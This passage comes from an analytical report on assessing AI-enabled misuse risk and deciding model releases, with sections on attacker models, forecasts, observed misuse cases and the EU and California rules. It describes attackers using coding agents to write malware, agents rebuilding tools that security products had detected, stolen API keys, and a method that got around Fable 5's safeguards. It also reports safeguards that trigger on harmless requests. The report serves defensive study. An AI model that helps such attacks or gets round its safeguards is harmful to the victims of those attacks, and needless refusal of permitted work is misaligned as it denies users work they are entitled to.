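| Cut A to 5% | 8% | 20% |
| Cut both to 15% | 15% | 15% |

Cox recommends game-theory models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. Here the defender would cut the attacker's chance of success on both routes to 15%, because an attacker who responds to the other defence succeeds 20% of the time.

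Such a model requires information about what attackers want, which routes they have and what they know about each one, rather than a forecast of how often they will use each route. This information can be just as hard to get. An attacker may care more about publicity than about success, or keep using a familiar method long after it has stopped being the best. The defender in the example would then have prepared for a cleverer opponent than the real one and accepted a 15% success rate when 8% was possible.

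Brown and Cox suggest another approach for when the defender doesn't know what attackers can learn. The defender lists every set of probabilities that fits the available evidence and chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the two-route example, if the share of attackers who adapt could be anything from none to all, attacks succeed at most 20% of the time after cutting A and at most 15% after cutting both, so the defender should cut both.

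The answer depends on which possibilities the defender is willing to rule out. If good evidence showed that at most half of attackers adapt, the worst case after cutting A would be 14% (half at 8% and half at 20%), and cutting A would be slightly better. The break-even point is when about 58% of attackers adapt, so the defender only needs to know whether the share is above or below that.

Neither approach protects against a route that nobody has listed. If an unlisted route C succeeds 25% of the time, an attacker who knows about it will succeed that often whichever defence the developer buys. Partly for this reason, Brown and Cox want governments to spend less effort on guessing where the next attack will come and more on helping power grids, hospitals and other systems keep working or recover quickly. A company with good backups that the gang can't reach will recover faster no matter how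 the gang got in.

### What forecasters expect

Some forecasters have tried the commenter's approach and estimated the final outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

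This forecast covers errors and accidents as well as misuse. The causes that forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents less often.

The survey's questions about cybercrime are closer to what SaferAI is trying to measure. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts forecast future losses under slow and rapid progress in AI:

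| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expect losses to more than double by 2031 even if progress is slow. They estimate that rapid progress would add another 52%, with a one-in-four chance of pushing losses to $93 billion or more. Many expect the increase to come largely from AI-enabled deception, including deepfakes and personalised messages, which the two benchmarks in SaferAI's models don't test.

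These forecasts can include the reactions of criminals, companies and the police, but they don't show how much each reaction matters. The $24 billion gap in 2031 is also not the total harm from AI, because criminals would use AI in the slow scenario too.

An advantage of the cybercrime forecasts is that people can check them against the FBI's figures each year. Murray and colleagues want to treat their own estimates the same way. If a model predicted that AI would multiply losses by ten and losses barely changed, they would review the model's assumptions. But they would need to know whether AI had helped criminals less than predicted or defenders had responded well enough to cancel out the help, which total losses can't show.

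## What does observed misuse show, and what does it miss?

Total losses can't show what criminals used AI for, so assessors also need records of what individual attackers did. Talos, Cisco's security research group, published unusually direct records of this kind on 4 August 2026.

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini log the user's requests on the user's own computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Talos learned from logs from attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

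Talos sorted the activity into three categories. Some attackers used AI as a software engineer to write malicious programs. Others used it to expand their criminal operations. The rest looked for flaws in other people's software, and Talos often couldn't tell whether they had permission.

The results varied a lot. A French-speaking operator had AI turn published research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The operator collected data from 54 of the 9,180 computers on the target list, or about 0.6%. A Spanish-speaking operator set up an agent that attacked apps by itself and copied one app's database, which had records of more than 1,300 users. Someone with long experience of bulk email had AI build a platform for tens of millions of addresses, but its messages kept failing a standard authenticity check. Much of the recorded work on that platform was AI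 repairing its own earlier changes. Another operator's AI tried about 1.9 million passwords without getting in.

Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection and that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Novices could produce working malicious programs, but these did little and the novices struggled to improve them. Experienced attackers got much more sophisticated results, including automated searches for unreported flaws. This fits the earlier suggestion that people with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners.

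The finding on skill is plausible but partly circular, because Talos judged many attackers' skill from the same logs that showed their results. Someone may look like a novice only because their project failed. AI's contribution can also be unclear. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 machines mining cryptocurrency at once and used AI to manage servers, but the recovered conversations don't show whether AI helped build the mining tools.

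### Other views of the attackers

Anthropic has published two large studies of misuse on its own service. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking. A Google Cloud threat report describes attackers who used AI to study the software in routers and similar devices. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026).

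| Observer | Who the actors were | What AI added | How the observer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasini | Novices to skilled hackers | Writing and running software, finding flaws | Logs that attackers exposed |
| Anthropic | Suspected state groups, criminals, spyware sellers, propagandists | Speed and scale at most stages of an attack | Activity on its own service |
| Guru and colleagues | Holders of 832 banned accounts | Mostly building malicious software and hiding it | Summaries of each account's activity |
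| Google Cloud | Unnamed attackers | Research into flaws in devices | Attackers' prompts |
| NCSC | Unnamed attackers in several sectors | Speed, scale, persistence and lower costs | Reports from organisations |
| FBI | Unnamed attackers | Automation, from scouting a network to stealing data | Reports to the FBI and its own investigations |

Anthropic provides the most detail on observed misuse. One of its cases is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and rebuilt any that had been detected. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated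 attackers. But it picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they show what some individuals can now do but provide little evidence about the typical attacker.

The government statements cover more victims but give less detail. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI didn't identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements show that the attacks are happening, but an assessor can't work out a rate from them.

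Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months of their study to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score is a sum of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact, not a forecast of harm. Adding these terms, rather than multiplying them as the formulas in the previous section do, lets Anthropic flag somebody who has built working malicious software but hasn't used it yet. Multiplication would score that case as zero.

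These results seem to contradict Talos on skill. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill explains about 8% of the variation in it. But Talos looked at what attackers managed to do, while Anthropic scored how worrying each case was, so a novice could score highly for an attack that failed. Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. If this excluded the least skilled users, the remaining accounts would have had a narrower range of skill, which would make the correlation look weaker.

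### Stolen and resold access

A developer that bans an account may be banning the wrong person. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a kind of password that also identifies the account to bill. Anyone who gets hold of the key can use the model through the owner's account.

Criminals now sell keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (Sophos, 2026). The NCSC blamed the rise in attacks on illegal resellers and cheap open-weight models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One attacker in Anthropic's report used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

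Some attackers take over whole models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for models or attempts to use stolen keys, but one group sent its full instructions for a hacking agent. Using a stranger's model would have kept the group anonymous, helped it avoid account bans and left the owner with the bill.

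Identity checks don't help much here, because the developer has correctly verified the owner. A sudden change in behaviour is a better clue, as when someone starts using an accounting firm's key to scan other companies' networks at night.

Stolen and resold access also makes the number of accounts an unreliable measure of the number of attackers. The developer may see a single busy customer when 50 criminals buy access from one reseller, or 50 attackers when one criminal uses 50 stolen keys. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study could therefore have been used by more or fewer than 832 people.

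### Who gets caught

Each observer sees only some of the attackers. A developer can read the requests on its own service but not on a competitor's. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that from late September, one hacker's agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and broke into about 100 companies. The hacker used both Claude Code and DeepSeek models, so Anthropic could have seen only part of the operation.

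Security firms find careless attackers more easily than careful ones. Talos could read only logs that attackers had left exposed. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* began with files from a server that an attacker was using to launch further attacks, which the server's owner copied before cleaning the machine. If careful attackers also tend to be more skilled, studies like these underestimate what the most skilled attackers do with AI.

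Government agencies depend on victims to notice an attack, recognise that AI played a part and report it. One of the FBI's warning signs is the word "artex" in network traffic. ARTEX is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test a network's defences, and attackers have adopted it. The FBI warns that attackers may change such traces, so this sign works best against those who leave them unchanged.

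Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers are the hardest to observe, but researchers can sometimes count the tools these attackers use. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the tool ARTEX was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count running to 24 November still found 8,427 of its control pages exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures how far the tool has spread, not how many attacks it has caused.

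Studies of hacking also miss other kinds of misuse. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. A newsletter by dexteringram summarises Juelich's July study, which drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one account, a commander asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches around military bases, and his fighters later captured a base. The question may have looked to the chatbot's developer like one about stunt riding. Interviews also miss things, because people misremember and those who left may differ from those who stayed.

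### From known cases to a total

Suppose a developer knows of 20 cases last year in which criminals used its model for a certain kind of attack. If the developer detected half of all such cases, there were about 40. If it detected a tenth, there were about 200. The developer can't tell which is right from the 20 cases alone. If it then improved its detection from a tenth to a fifth, it would find about 40 cases the next year even if the amount of misuse hadn't changed.

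The mix of attackers can be misleading as well. In this version of the example, the developer catches careless attackers far more often than careful ones:

| Attackers | Known cases | Share detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 18 | 50% | 36 |
| Careful | 2 | 5% | 40 |
| All | 20 | 26% | 76 |

Careful attackers make up a tenth of the known cases but more than half of the estimated total. That total is also very uncertain because it relies on only two careful cases, and one more would add 20 to it.

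Finding no cases of misuse can be weak evidence that none occurred. If ten groups tried to use the model for a biological attack and the developer had a 5% chance of noticing each, the developer would notice none of them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The developer could estimate its detection rate by comparing lists, as in the earlier example of two teams looking for harmful uses. Suppose security firms find ten cases involving its model without its help, and it already knew about three of them. It has then detected about 30% of cases, so its 20 known cases imply a total of about 67. Such overlaps do occur. For example, Microsoft had publicly described one of the Russian group's methods two months before Anthropic's report came out. The estimated total will be too low if both lists favour the same cases.

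### Revising an assessment

NIST's advice to compare past predictions with what happened is only useful if the developer corrects for detection first. Suppose it predicted 50 attempts in the first year and a 10% chance of success, which would mean 5 successful attacks. It then finds 20 attempts, of which 4 succeeded. Victims are more likely to notice an attack that works, so suppose the developer learns of half the successes but only a fifth of the failures:

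| | Forecast | Known cases | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 20 | 88 |
| Successful attacks | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Success rate | 10% | 20% | 9% |

After the correction, the known cases suggest that the developer expected too few attempts and was nearly right about the success rate. Without the correction, they suggest that it expected too many attempts and too low a success rate. Given the corrected figures, the developer should improve its estimate of how many people try, perhaps by looking for resold access, before it spends more on measuring how well the model hacks.

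A single case can also expose a bad assumption. SaferAI's high estimate for ransomware against small businesses was 588 attempts per gang per year. The hacker in Forlini's article tried more than twice as many targets in a few weeks, for about $5,000. This suggests that the range should extend further upwards. It doesn't prove the average wrong, because breaking into a website is only part of a ransomware attack and this hacker made the news for being unusual.

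Threat profiles need similar changes. Anthropic describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier, which supports the earlier warning about profiles based on the number of attackers. Few developers are likely to have listed the end use in the Boko Haram case.

### Predictions that people can check

Assessors can test their understanding of attackers by publishing predictions before the evidence arrives. On 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others did this in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out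 how. This one examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack.

Predictions of this kind can be checked only after such an attack. The current wave of hacking doesn't settle them, because the FBI hasn't identified who is behind it and ransomware or espionage wouldn't count as terrorism. When an attack comes, investigators will need to find out which model the attackers used and how they got access to it. That may be impossible if the attackers ran the model privately. People may also disagree about which attack was the first "major" one. A single attack would test all nine predictions together, so even a good score could be partly luck.

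Having them on paper is still valuable. After a disaster, people tend to remember having expected it, and a dated list makes that harder.

The British government has made predictions with nearer deadlines. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Anyone can check this by November 2028, if they agree on what counts as "AI-powered". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's chief executive also spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That forecast is much harder to score, because a "real prospect" could mean 20% or 80%, and the absence of a rise wouldn't prove it wrong.

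### Faster versions of old attacks, or a delay?

Most of the known cases suggest that AI speeds up attacks people already knew how to carry out. The NCSC said in its November statement that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools provided no capability a typical attacker couldn't already get. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. For terrorism, CSIS expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and many of the uses people fear remain hypothetical, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center.

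Part of this impression may come from how analysts sort their evidence. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, which has no category for an AI agent that chooses its next step and carries out most of an attack alone. The attacker with the highest score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. Software that let Claude link the techniques together set that attacker apart, so a list of techniques would make the operation look ordinary.

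Speed and price can also change who gets attacked. The hacker with $5,000 paid about $50 for each successful break-in. At that price, criminals can afford to attack companies that would never have been worth a skilled person's time.

Today's cases may instead lag behind what attackers could do. Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its stronger Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. Anthropic credits its extra safeguards for the lack of hacking cases involving the stronger models, but attackers may also have needed more time.

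Meanwhile, AI models have shown more hacking ability in tests than in known attacks. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test UK AISI had built, even though the testers hadn't planted a flaw in it.

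Observers also take time to notice changes in attacks. Martin wrote on 3 November that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September.

Both readings can be true. The first is a good guide for a company deciding what to fix this week, because most attackers still get in through old weaknesses. The second matters more to a developer about to release a stronger model, because past cases involved weaker models and show only the minimum that attackers might do with the new one. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, then between April and July 2027 attackers could have abilities like those in the December test. If observers look for new kinds of attack and are still finding only faster versions of familiar ones at the end of 2027,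 the first reading will be much more convincing.

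## How should a release be decided when the attacker's abilities remain unknown?

A developer with a finished model can't wait until the end of 2027 to see whether attackers have invented anything new. The developer could release the model if the model's measured capability is below a threshold, if its estimated harm is below a limit, or if it adds little to what is already available. Or the developer could withhold the model until somebody shows it is safe.

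These rules can give different answers from the same evidence. Suppose the developer of the coding-and-biology model has these invented results:

| Rule | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability below a threshold | Scores 45 on a test of dangerous abilities, threshold 60 | Release |
| Harm below a limit | Average estimate $300 million a year, 5% chance of more than $2 billion, limit $500 million | Release, unless the limit applies to the high estimate |
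| Little added | Best downloadable model scores 42 | Release, if 3 points is "little" |
| Safety shown | Nobody can show that a well-funded attacker couldn't get it to 60 | Withhold |

The choice of rule depends largely on what the developer is willing to assume about attackers it has never seen.

### A threshold for capability or a limit on harm

The best argument for a capability threshold is that a developer can test its model but can't test the conditions it will be released into, including attackers' abilities. The developer can set the threshold in advance, outsiders can repeat the test, and a manager eager to release will find the score hard to dispute. The rule can still allow the release of a model above the threshold if its safeguards are good enough.

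Whoever sets the threshold has to decide which attackers matter and how much help they need. The rule works only if no other attacker needs much less help, and if nobody gets much more out of the model than the testers did. An insider who lacks one piece of advice could be dangerous with a model far below the threshold. The score also leaves out price, so a model that costs a hundredth as much as its predecessor could do more harm even with the same score.

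A limit on estimated harm can take all of this into account. It also measures what people care about, and lets a developer compare hacking risks with biological ones on one scale. But the estimate depends on how many attackers there are and how they will react, the two things the developer knows least about. SaferAI's estimate for one ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. A limit of $500 million falls inside that range, so the same estimate could support either releasing the model or withholding it.

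The first draft of NIST's AI 800-1 recommended comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold to decide whether to deploy a model. In comments on the draft, Jonas Schuett and four colleagues at GovAI replied that risk estimates were still too unreliable for that. They consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably, so they would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would work out which level of capability would cause unacceptable harm, then test whether the model had reached it. The risk estimate could still inform the final decision but wouldn't determine it.

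Setting the threshold early doesn't correct a bad estimate. If the developer thinks there are 10 capable groups and there are actually 100, it will probably set the threshold too high, and every test against that threshold will repeat the mistake. But it still helps to make the estimate months before a release, when the developer has time to hear criticism and less to gain from a low figure. In the last week before a launch, the developer could much more easily change one doubtful assumption to get the answer it wants.

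### Comparing models or demanding proof

A developer that compares its model with existing ones needs to know little about attackers. If the new model is no better, cheaper or easier to use than one attackers can already download, a gang with private tools and a lone beginner both gain little from it, so the developer doesn't need to know how many of either exist.

But this works only if the comparison covers everything attackers might do with the model. Two models can have the same hacking score when only one is good at imitating people's writing, and nobody will compare them on imitation unless someone has listed it as a use. Small additions to risk can also accumulate over several releases. To partly limit this, Schuett and colleagues suggested to NIST that developers should choose not to publish the weights of a model that is more capable than all existing models. Open-weight models could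 then catch up with the best closed models but not overtake them, though they could still become steadily more dangerous as the closed models improved.

Requiring proof of safety puts the burden on the developer. In nuclear energy and aviation, companies prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Schuett and colleagues recommended safety cases to NIST for the most capable models. The developer would have to explain which tests it ran and why they were sufficient, so a reader could notice if it had forgotten to consider insiders. It would also have to assume that unknown attackers are capable until there is evidence that they aren't, because overestimating attackers is safer than underestimating them when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

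But nobody can show that every possible attacker would fail, so a company that applied the rule literally would never release a strong model. Companies will therefore be tempted to accept weaker proof. Schuett and colleagues expected that early safety cases might consist simply of an argument that a model was within its capability thresholds, which would make this rule much the same as a threshold.

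The words "in a particular setting" are more useful, because a developer that can't show its model is safe for everyone may still be able to show that it is safe enough for 150 organisations whose staff and purposes it has checked. Insiders could still misuse the model and thieves could still steal it, but the developer no longer has to make assumptions about everyone in the world.

### What the EU and California require

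*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, combines several of these rules. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, a developer defines measurable levels based on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It has to justify why these levels keep the risk acceptable, apply them with a safety margin, and release the model only if the risk passes. If the risk is too high, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It may also have to restrict or withdraw the model.

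The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and people defeating its safeguards. Developers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. If a developer couldn't find qualified outside evaluators, it has to treat that as further uncertainty.

The developer must explain its margin to the EU's AI Office in the same report that lists its assumptions about use and the conditions that would undermine its case. Suppose it wrote that its case would fail if any downloadable model could help with a step its own model refuses. If a rival then published such a model, the developer would have to update its report, even though its own model hadn't changed. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also require an update. For its most capable models, the developer generally has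 to send a new report at least every six months.

This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because the developer must say in advance what would change its mind. But the developer still chooses its own levels, describes its own attackers and decides what margin is "appropriate". The AI Office can challenge these choices, but the Code sets no number for it to enforce.

In the Code's security rules, Samwald and colleagues exempt a developer from protecting a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model, because a thief could download the better one. But they don't explain how to compare models with different strengths. By Raschka's estimate of the lag in general ability, a developer that used only a general score could stop protecting a closed model about three months after release, even if the model were still better than any downloadable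 one at hacking or biology. The AI Office should read the exemption as covering only models that are inferior in every dangerous ability. The developer's other duties, including safeguards against misuse, continue either way.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that don't sign the Code have to show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai aren't listed as signatories.

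The AI Office can enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

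California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They also have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the law doesn't set a level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

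### How large should the margin be?

It isn't clear that any developer has published its safety margin as a number. Samwald and colleagues require developers to give details of the margin in their report to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary with sensitive parts removed, so a number could exist without outsiders knowing it.

One way to choose a margin is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing the model now, instead of after three more months of work, would bring benefits worth $300 million. If the model is above the threshold, releasing it now would cause an expected $30 billion of harm that the extra work would have prevented. The benefits equal the expected harm when the chance of being above the threshold is 1% ($300 million ÷ $30 billion), so the developer should release now only if it is at least 99% sure that the model is below the threshold.

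If the test's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, 99% confidence requires a margin of about 19 points (2.33 × 8). With the threshold at 60, the model would have to score 41 or less, so the developer could not yet release the model in the example, which scored 45. If the expected harm were only $3 billion, 90% confidence would be enough, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points and allow the release. A developer should therefore want a much larger margin for biological weapons than for ordinary fraud.

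The weak point in this calculation is the standard deviation of 8. If the true value were 12, the first margin would be 28 points instead of 19. The errors are also unlikely to be symmetrical, because bad prompts and short runs usually make a model look weaker than it is.

A developer could estimate the errors better by comparing each earlier model's score at release with the highest score anyone had got from it a year later. If the scores had typically risen by 5 to 25 points, a 10-point margin would often have been too small. But ten earlier models are too few to show what happens in the worst 1% of cases, and some attackers may have got higher scores in private, so the size of the margin for rare catastrophes is still mostly a judgement.

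A developer that retests a closed model every month can use a smaller margin, because the margin mainly needs to cover that month's improvements and the time needed to respond.

### What developers have done

Some developers have added safeguards before they were sure they needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against biological misuse, although the company hadn't determined that the model had reached the threshold that required it. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

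In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), writing that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

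In June Anthropic released the next model in two versions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but on some sensitive topics the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations doing security or biomedical research could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

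When the attacker is unknown, releasing a model in versions like this works better than a single yes-or-no decision, because the developer can give each group as much access as it can justify and expand that access as it learns more. But the public version is only as safe as its safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July both models were available again, and a new filter stopped that method in more than 99% of cases. This is a good result against a known method, but it is little evidence that the filter would stop a new one.

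On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improved. Some launches had been delayed as a result, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

People can easily confuse this pause, which affects what the public can use now, with a training delay that Anthropic announced the same day. The company postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. That delay affects which models will exist next year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then.

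The pause is close to the rule that a developer should withhold a model until it can show that the model is safe. Outsiders could judge the pause better if Anthropic published how well the filters must work before releases resume. Without such a standard, Anthropic could resume releases because of commercial pressure, even if the filters had not improved.

### What caution costs

Safeguards also affect people who mean no harm. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In a hypothetical month with a million sessions, 100 of them malicious, safeguards that trigger in 4% of sessions would affect 40,000, at least 39,900 of them harmless. Many of those users would still get a useful answer from the weaker model, so the safeguards would deprive them of much less than withholding Fable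 5 altogether would.

Restricting a model to selected defenders has greater drawbacks. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains popular software is less likely to be selected than a large technology company, but attackers can still target the hospital and the volunteer. When a developer withholds a model from everyone, defenders lose the chance to use it to find flaws before somebody else releases a similar one.

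Delaying a release can also delay treatments that would have saved lives, although nobody can say whose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still wants AI development to slow down because he thinks safety work needs time to catch up. A developer can reduce this harm by restricting only the dangerous abilities, but in biology these often overlap with the abilities researchers need.

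### If other developers release anyway

The usual objection to restraint is that attackers will use another company's model, so the cautious developer loses customers and influence without making the public safer. This partly applies to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in hacking ability the same month, so Anthropic couldn't have controlled access to that level of ability by itself.

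Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He considers six weeks a substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Their estimate doesn't cover the pause on releases, which could matter more for misuse in the short term.

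Withholding a model is most useful when the developer is ahead of its competitors and defenders use the extra time to fix flaws. It achieves much less if several competitors are already ahead or defenders do nothing.

One company's caution could also influence others. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI faster, and that safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. Anthropic may plausibly both improve its rivals' safety practices and speed up their work, but it's hard to tell which effect is larger because nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without Anthropic.

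Caution may cost companies less than they fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay of its next model. But investors may also have been reacting to other news, and a long pause would cost more than a short one.

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Constantin reports that Amodei wants a federal law requiring companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei also wants companies to coordinate, which he says would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A common rule would help when several companies would each prefer to wait but release because they expect the others to. It would do less to restrain developers in countries that didn't adopt it.

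Until there is such a rule, a developer that justifies a release by pointing to its rivals should at least name the model attackers could use instead and show that attackers can already get it. "Someone will release this soon" is a much weaker argument, because defenders could use the time before that happens.
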